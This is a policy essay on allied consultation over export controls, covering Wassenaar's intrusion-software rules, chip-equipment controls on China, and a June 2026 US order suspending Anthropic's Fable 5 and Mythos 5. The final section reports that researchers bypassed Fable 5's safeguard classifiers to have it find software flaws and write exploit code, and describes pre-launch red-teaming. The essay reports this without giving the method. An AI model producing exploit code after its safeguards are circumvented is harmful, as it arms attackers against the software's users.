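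### The intrusion-software entry of 2013

Wassenaar returned to controls on code after the Arab Spring of 2011, when it emerged that Western companies had sold repressive governments the means to spy on their opponents. Privacy International, a British campaign group, and others pressed Britain to restrict the trade. In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members to control two kinds of surveillance technology (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The other, which caused most of the trouble, involved intrusion software.

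Wassenaar defined intrusion software as software that is designed to escape detection or defeat a computer's defences, and that either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that the program obeys outside instructions. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, such as the kits that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. They also controlled the technology needed to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself.

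But people who defend computers need much of the same technology. A security researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to show the software's maker that the danger is real. Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Just Security warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered spying tools but not vulnerability research or self-updating programs.

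### The American draft of May 2015

The European Union adopted the new entry in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015). On 20 May 2015 the United States published only a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and removed most of the usual exemptions. It explicitly covered penetration-testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Officials could ask an applicant for source code, and would normally refuse a licence for anything with a "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

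Suppose an engineer in Boston finds such a flaw in a German company's software and writes an exploit to prove it. Under the draft, she might have needed a licence to send the exploit to the company, and her application would have faced a presumption of refusal. Showing the exploit to a French colleague in the same office could have counted as a deemed export. She could probably have avoided the licence by publishing everything, but then criminals would have seen the flaw before the company could fix it.

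BIS wrote in the draft that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS", and gave the public two months to comment on whether it would harm legitimate research. The question was sensible, but it came 17 months after the United States had agreed to the entry. CompTIA's *Industry Continues Push for Major Overhaul of Proposed Rule* counts 264 responses and calls them overwhelmingly negative. BIS withdrew the draft.

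At a congressional hearing in January 2016, Ann Ganzer of the State Department said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016)). Privacy International (2017) and other groups that had wanted controls on surveillance blamed an "opaque consultation process" for the problems with the entry.

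The common Wassenaar text caused only part of the problem. BIS had added its own restrictions, including the removal of exemptions for commercially available software. Other members had put the same entry into national law without comparable opposition, perhaps because they interpreted it more narrowly. But security companies also objected to Wassenaar's definition, and the control on technology would have been a problem however carefully BIS had drafted its rule.

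### Renegotiating the text, 2016 to 2017

In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software (Carnegie Endowment (2016)). By then every other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement had implemented the entry, the security specialist Katie Moussouris wrote in The Hill (*Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*). These members had little reason to reopen it, and in December 2016 they rejected the American proposals.

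Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, both outside security experts, joined the American delegation at the technical meetings from June 2016 and explained how researchers worked. Moussouris cited WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in May 2017. She argued that under the 2013 wording, defenders might have waited days or weeks for licences before sharing their analysis with colleagues abroad.

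In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

- The control on software now covered only programs designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of any designed to operate or communicate with it.
- Software that carried out updates authorised by a system's owner or operator became exempt.
- The technology controls no longer applied to reporting vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents.

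Governments kept the right to check that people claiming the last exemption qualified for it. The definition of intrusion software did not change, and Hinck thought it might still cover some legitimate security products. The correction came four years after the original decision and two and a half years after the American draft. The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021.

### Would earlier consultation have helped?

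Consulting specialists earlier would probably have prevented most of the trouble over intrusion software. Researchers were already reporting flaws across borders in 2013, and a specialist could have explained then everything the 2017 exemptions relied on. The governments had consulted one another, as Wassenaar required, but their delegates did not know enough about how security researchers worked. Once all the members had agreed on a text, its mistakes were also hard to correct because any change required consensus.

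The encryption controls failed because buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, usually from countries whose governments saw more benefit than danger in selling it. Neither consultation nor better drafting could have saved the controls. Companies, cryptographers and several allies explained their objections for years, and American officials understood them well enough.

The market for intrusion tools may have been easier to control, since the buyers were governments and the sellers included well-known European companies. But Hinck notes that further sales of surveillance tools by European companies to Middle Eastern rulers became public even after the EU added the tools to its control list.

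## Chip-making equipment: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan since 2018

The machines that make advanced computer chips are much easier to control than code. They are large and expensive, they need regular servicing by the manufacturer, and only a few companies can build them. Most of those companies are in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. If all three governments refuse a sale, the buyer has few other suppliers, but if one allows it, that country's companies can take orders the other two governments have blocked.

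### Which machines have no substitute

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a circuit pattern onto the coating and etches the pattern into the film. Between steps, it inspects the wafer for defects.

The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and prints the finest patterns. The best of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion. Japan's Nikon also makes immersion machines but sells far fewer.

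The other steps have more competition. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make machines for deposition and etching. So does Tokyo Electron in Japan, which also makes most of the machines that coat wafers. KLA, an American company, leads in inspection. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching machine may therefore be able to buy a Japanese one, whereas the Dutch government alone can stop the sale of an EUV machine.

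A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times in an immersion machine. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses its DUV machines this way to make AI processors for Huawei. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders reckon that only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At that rate, SMIC would need twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. The method is slow and costly, but immersion machines became the main subject of dispute between the allies because they can make such chips without EUV.

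### The EUV machine that stayed in the Netherlands

In 2018 a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The United States wanted to stop the sale but had no legal power to do so. Its export law generally covered a foreign-made machine going to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and this machine fell below the threshold.

Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, raised ASML's planned sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China with the Dutch Prime Minister, Mark Rutte. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. This account comes from *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, which cites the episode as proof that a president can get results without new laws. The Dutch have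 barred EUV sales to China since 2019.

The Americans applied pressure, but they objected before the machine shipped, gave reasons, and had to leave the decision to the Dutch. The Dutch had less freedom in later disputes.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they worked for a foreign company. American officials had discussed similar controls with the Dutch and the Japanese for months without reaching agreement. The United States acted first, partly to show that it would bear the costs it was asking its allies to accept.

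The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included a promise to consult about later changes. Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and extended the existing bar on EUV machines to the more advanced immersion machines.

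| | American companies | Japanese companies | Dutch companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New controls on advanced equipment** | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023, 289 days later | 1 September 2023, 329 days later |
| **Servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories** | Barred since October 2022 | Still allowed in 2026 | Still allowed in 2026 |

The second gap matters because the machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, unlike American companies, could still service equipment in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, including machines they could no longer sell there.

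### What China bought in the gap

Chinese companies bought heavily while the allies were preparing their rules. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Hindustan Times gives annual shares of about 15 per cent for 2022 and 40 per cent for 2024.

The gap did not cause all of this increase. ASML said that many of the machines it delivered in 2023 were for old orders it had been unable to fill, and customers elsewhere were buying less, which raised China's share. Many of the machines were also older models that none of the three governments restricted. But the Dutch government had announced its plans in March 2023, almost six months before the rules took effect, so Chinese buyers who expected to lose access had good reason to buy sooner.

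The 329-day delay gave Chinese companies time to stockpile, but they probably benefited more from the types of machine the Dutch rules left out and the licences the Dutch government kept granting. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's chip factories had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. By that estimate, more than half of the machines arrived after all three countries had adopted controls.

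### How American law reached Dutch machines

The United States dealt with some of these omissions by extending its own law. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold for American parts from 25 per cent to zero for certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories. This covered two ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, that the Dutch rules did not control. ASML now needed US permission to ship these models from the Netherlands to those factories.

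The Dutch government responded by controlling the two models itself. Amuse on X notes that ASML told its shareholders in September 2024 that the Dutch government would take over the models' licensing from the American government. The Netherlands regained the right to decide on licences, but only after adopting a control that the United States had already imposed.

In December 2024 the United States went further with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei in 2020. The rule applies American export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, whatever share of their value comes from American parts. Under the new version, chip-making equipment could fall under American law merely because it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost all such equipment does.

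The rule exempted equipment from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because they had comparable controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. Three months earlier, the United States had offered a similar incentive to countries that matched its controls on quantum computers. An exempt government keeps its own licensing system and can use its judgement in individual cases, but Washington can end the exemption if that government's controls fall too far behind.

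### Consultation or pressure?

The American case for pressure is that allies profit from delay. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes allied companies "backfilling" the orders that American companies have to refuse. In it, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that chip-making equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third. A government with that much trade at stake can always find reasons to keep talking, and its companies make more sales each month the talks continue.

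Dutch officials accept that some controls are necessary but insist on deciding which ones themselves. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country was responsible for its own security and export control policy, and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The same article cites the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research institute, as saying that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that Europeans have doubts about American policy towards it, which is a more basic disagreement. In terms of the undercutting game, the Dutch may simply estimate a smaller security loss from selling to China.

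Japan presented its 2023 rules as its own decision and did not name China in them. This let the government cooperate with Washington without openly joining a campaign against its largest trading partner. Japanese companies have at least as much at stake in China as ASML does. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Hindustan Times notes that it accounts for an even larger share of Tokyo Electron's.

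ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further restrictions would push China to develop competing machines faster. Some evidence supports this. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But the Chinese government wanted its own equipment industry before the controls began, and ASML would make this argument whether or not it was right.

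The evidence suggests that the consultation was real but became more coercive. The Dutch and the Japanese had months to give their views before October 2022, and considerable freedom to choose what to control in 2023. From October 2023, they were mostly negotiating over whether their own officials or American ones would refuse export licences.

### The Trade and Technology Council

The United States had also made a general promise to consult the European Union. The two set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, they agreed to hold technical consultations on planned export rules and, where appropriate, to consult before introducing controls outside international groups such as Wassenaar. The promise set no minimum period, did not make objections binding, and left each side to judge when consultation was appropriate.

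It was most useful after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when both sides already wanted to restrict the same exports to Russia. They adopted similar controls within days, so the United States exempted EU countries from its extraterritorial rules on Russia. The two sides did not both want the same restrictions on chip equipment for China, and the European Commission could not have settled the matter anyway, because member states issue the licences. Washington therefore negotiated directly with the Dutch government.

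### The tier rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for AI chip exports. Eighteen allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, could buy the chips largely without limits. Most other countries faced national caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could not buy them. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced AI models, unless their makers had already published them.

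The rule split the European Union's single market, placing ten members in the top group and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one. The Commission publicly objected on the day of the announcement. The Trade and Technology Council's promise should have applied to a rule like this, but the EU's formal chance to comment came during the 120 days after publication, along with everyone else's.

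The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allies got most of what they wanted, though probably more because of the change of government in Washington than because of any consultation procedure.

### Selling chips to China

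The United States also relaxed its own restrictions while asking allies for stricter ones. In July 2025 it reversed a three-month-old restriction on the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. He said he had informed President Xi but mentioned no discussion with allies.

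Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China by late 2026. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained that it made no sense for Washington to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips. Europeans had made much the same complaint about American exception requests in CoCom.

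American officials could answer that a chip is less valuable to China than a machine that can make thousands of them, and that selling chips may reduce demand for Chinese ones. The argument is reasonable, but allies needed to hear it before the decision to defend their own refusals to companies such as ASML.

The United States has also bargained with China over rules that bind allied companies. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their majority-owned affiliates, including those in allied countries. It then agreed to suspend this rule for a year as part of a truce with China. European suppliers that had started checking who owned their customers could stop, but their governments had taken no part in the deal.

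### A deadline for allies

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026. The bill would add a timetable to the pressure on allies. Its sponsors wanted to stop companies from selling China any equipment it cannot make itself, including immersion machines, and from servicing machines at factories run by five Chinese chipmakers.

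*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the Senate version would work. American officials would first seek comparable controls from allied governments, and 150 days after the bill became law they would have to determine whether they had succeeded. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. ModernAction, a site that summarises bills, adds that to do so they would have to certify that the delay served national security and that the allies were taking clear steps towards alignment. If diplomatic efforts had been exhausted and further delay would do material harm, the Commerce Department would have to impose its own restrictions on the foreign equipment.

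If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the longest extension would end on 17 August. Chinese buyers would know these dates too and could use the time to order machines and spare parts, as they did in 2023.

An ally could object throughout this period, but it could permanently avoid the American controls only by adopting its own. The Senate bill as introduced required those controls to have the "same practical effect" as the American ones. It also required officials to brief Congress on the talks after 90 days. The House version set a 240-day deadline, the same as the Senate's with its full extension. Existing law asks the president to seek consistent allied controls only as far as possible. The Amuse on X newsletter argues that replacing this with a fixed test would leave Trump less room to bargain.

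Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, defends the bill's order of partnership first and extraterritorial controls second. That is better for allies than learning of a rule on the day it takes effect. But *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, calls the idea that the United States can align allied controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

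Allied and commercial objections changed the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that an early revision was narrower but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. Lawmakers later replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement to get American permission, according to Eastland. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen was still trying to stop the whole bill in late November, and said so on a visit to Beijing.

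In early December congressional leaders approved adding the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill was not yet law, and the Dutch Prime Minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. European companies defied American orders in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but ASML would find that hard because it needs American components, software and customers to keep making its machines.

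### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

While Congress was working on the bill, the State Department was building a voluntary coalition called Pax Silica to secure the supply chains for AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025. They agreed to work together on a long list of technologies, from minerals to "frontier foundation models", according to Resources Review, an Australian trade publication.

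The Netherlands did not sign the Pax Silica declaration at first, although ASML makes it one of the most important countries in the supply chain. It joined in June 2026 with Germany, Greece and the European Union, as Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) reports. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The argument over ASML continued after the Netherlands joined, and Dutch ministers kept lobbying against the MATCH Act.

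On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. It defines two things for the signatories to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, or whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could cause significant risks.
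- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms that the supply chains depend on.

The declaration does not require signatories to notify or consult one another before they license a sale, publish information, launch a product or impose a restriction. Signatories call protection "a shared endeavor", reaffirm the importance of cooperation in enforcing their respective policies, and resolve to set up working groups. The declaration lacks Wassenaar's reporting of refused licences and has no procedure for objections. It also leaves "hostile actors" undefined, so two signatories could disagree about whether a Chinese chipmaker is one.

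The declaration does not strengthen an ally's right to advance notice, although members of the proposed working group on AI security and resilience, one of five, could agree on a notification procedure later. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The declaration did not entitle signatories hosting such data centres to advance notice of the rule.

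Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, A News reported, citing the Financial Times. It is not clear that any of them did.

In September, meanwhile, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for their governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents, VOA reported. The mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, and it would cover incidents that had already happened rather than planned releases.

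## The US order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States cut its allies off in one evening from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that the American company Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Customers used the models over the internet and had no copies of their own, so Anthropic could switch them off everywhere at once. By contrast, the United States had talked to the Dutch and Japanese governments for months before it restricted sales of chip-making equipment in October 2022.

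### Project Glasswing and the launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to publicly release Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which Defense One (2026) describes as an effort to give selected security researchers and organisations early access. They could then find and fix flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic chose the participants, and American agencies were not guaranteed a place. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the main US cyber defence agency could not use the model, although other parts of the government could. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to a copy of its website that Robelk posted in *Fable 5 is gone from model lists*.

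The European Union had to negotiate with Anthropic for access. The talks lasted months, and Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work on the terms, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU agency with access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported.

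On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

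Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Britain therefore had advance notice of the launch and a chance to examine the model, but these came from Anthropic.

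### The evening of 12 June

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a narrower way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. White House officials then asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency replied that a user could remove the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

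The administration first gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Calls between the two sides followed. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21pm in London), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm Eastern (about 3am on Saturday in London).

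The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It also mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*), but did not explain how they might do so.

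Under the order, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company disabled the models for everyone.

### How a letter to one company reached every ally

US export regulations let the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department can issue one within hours because the letter does not require a published rule, a comment period or a change to the list of controlled goods.

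Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set up interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

This second power already distinguished between allies and adversaries, but the letter applied to all foreign persons, including people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States and organisations incorporated elsewhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". By comparison, the chip-equipment rule of December 2024 exempted 33 countries.

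The order also covered deemed exports. A French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices needed a licence to use Fable 5, as did a Chinese or British colleague, but an American criminal did not. *The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises the directive for sorting people by nationality rather than by threat.

The government may have included allies because a ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade. A Chinese user could have opened an account in London or worked through a company in a friendly country. A ban on foreign adversaries alone would also have changed little, since Anthropic already blocked them. Neither reason explains why the order made no exception for allied governments.

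Lawyers also doubted that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but does not receive the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it works. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

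Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay rejects this argument because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the compiled form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

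The procedure also gave diplomats no formal opportunity to raise the effect on allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but according to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require their formal agreement. On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, reproduced in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when the government had first warned Anthropic, but not whether it had warned any other government.

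### Two accounts of the cause

Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the government then issued the order reluctantly.

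Other officials described something less than a flat refusal. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), they say that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been available. An official told Fox Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

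Anthropic argued that the flaw did not justify the demand. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's later tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit code.

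The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. However, it named the models, so others could check the claim, and the government published no comparable evidence. The tests show only that the reported technique gave an attacker little that was new, not what a skilled attacker might have achieved by developing it further. The NSA reportedly took a much more pessimistic view of the safeguards. After the fix, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. In July, when a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the same centre.

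The bypass also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. A second reported motive fits better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor later connected these worries to a South Korean telecommunications company, but the company's role is unclear, as is whether there was any Chinese access. If officials believed that China was using Mythos, that would help explain their haste, though removing one partner would have been a more obvious remedy than cutting off every foreigner.

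### What allied governments knew

No available account shows that the United States told any allied government about the order before sending it, though some may have received a private warning. The European Commission first responded that it had "taken note of Anthropic's statement", according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. This suggests that the Commission was relying on the company for information, but it doesn't prove that Washington had said nothing.

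British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The article also says that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. A comment quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* says hospitals were only piloting it, which is more plausible because the model had been public for only three days. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was more concerned about defence, and pointed to the use of advanced models in drones and cybersecurity.

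ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it could no longer join Glasswing, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. The agency had been invited but did not yet have the model, although The Next Web listed it among the organisations that did. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026) reported on 14 June that the European Commission said measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners. Commission officials, who had until then negotiated with Anthropic, then opened talks with the White House.

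In Canada, some of Legion LegalTech's developers lost the tool they worked with, and the order would have kept them cut off even if Anthropic had found a way to restore access for Americans. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that essential services could fail together if they all depended on one model.

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France a few days after the order. Amodei and the heads of other AI companies joined them, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that they did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. The leaders did discuss a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. Trump met Amodei at the summit and later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. There is no evidence that the allies' complaints changed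 his mind.

More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. They argued that the order made it harder to find and repair software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rival systems, including a freely available Chinese one. The second argument weakened the case for the ban, but also undercut the first, because defenders could have used the rival systems while they waited if those were nearly as good.

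### How access returned

Accounts of the return differ. Mayer Brown puts the first relaxation one week after the order, for example, and Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, says that Anthropic had already brought Fable 5 back in June with nationality checks. The letters from the Commerce Department and Anthropic's own statements settle most of these points:

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
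|---|---|---|
| **9 to 12 June** | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| **12 to 26 June** | No customers | No customers |
| **26 to 30 June** | No customers | US organisations approved by the Commerce Department, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| **From 1 July** | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The US first relaxed the order in a letter dated 26 June, two weeks after issuing it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, so Thubron's account cannot be right. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports more than 100 approved organisations,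 all American.

A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government still could not. The department had evidently decided to trust some foreigners if an American employer was responsible for them.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic announced no nationality checks, which were unnecessary because foreign nationals no longer needed a licence. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic agreed to work with the US government on security protocols for future releases and to report malicious use of its models. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

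Foreign Glasswing partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 immediately. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners. The law no longer required a licence for them, but Anthropic was evidently unwilling to act without the government's agreement. ENISA received access after months of further negotiation, and for defensive use only.

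### Speed and the harm to allied defenders

There is a reasonable case for acting without consultation. Fable 5 was in public use, and if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, any delay would have given attackers more time to exploit it. Each government told about the flaw could also have leaked it, and attackers might then have rushed to use it before the shutdown. Anthropic could restore the models later, so a mistaken order would interrupt access for days or weeks. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the government's handling of the case partly by saying it had addressed its concerns in just two weeks.

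This argument supports a quick shutdown, but not one carried out without telling allies. Officials could have called London and Brussels as they sent the letter, without delaying it. The argument is also weaker for the following two weeks, when officials held daily talks with Anthropic and drew up a list of more than 100 organisations they trusted. They could have included the UK AI Security Institute, which had already tested the safeguards.

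A general exemption for Britain would have been harder to apply, because Anthropic could not tell which users were British. A list of named organisations avoided this problem, as the letter of 26 June showed.

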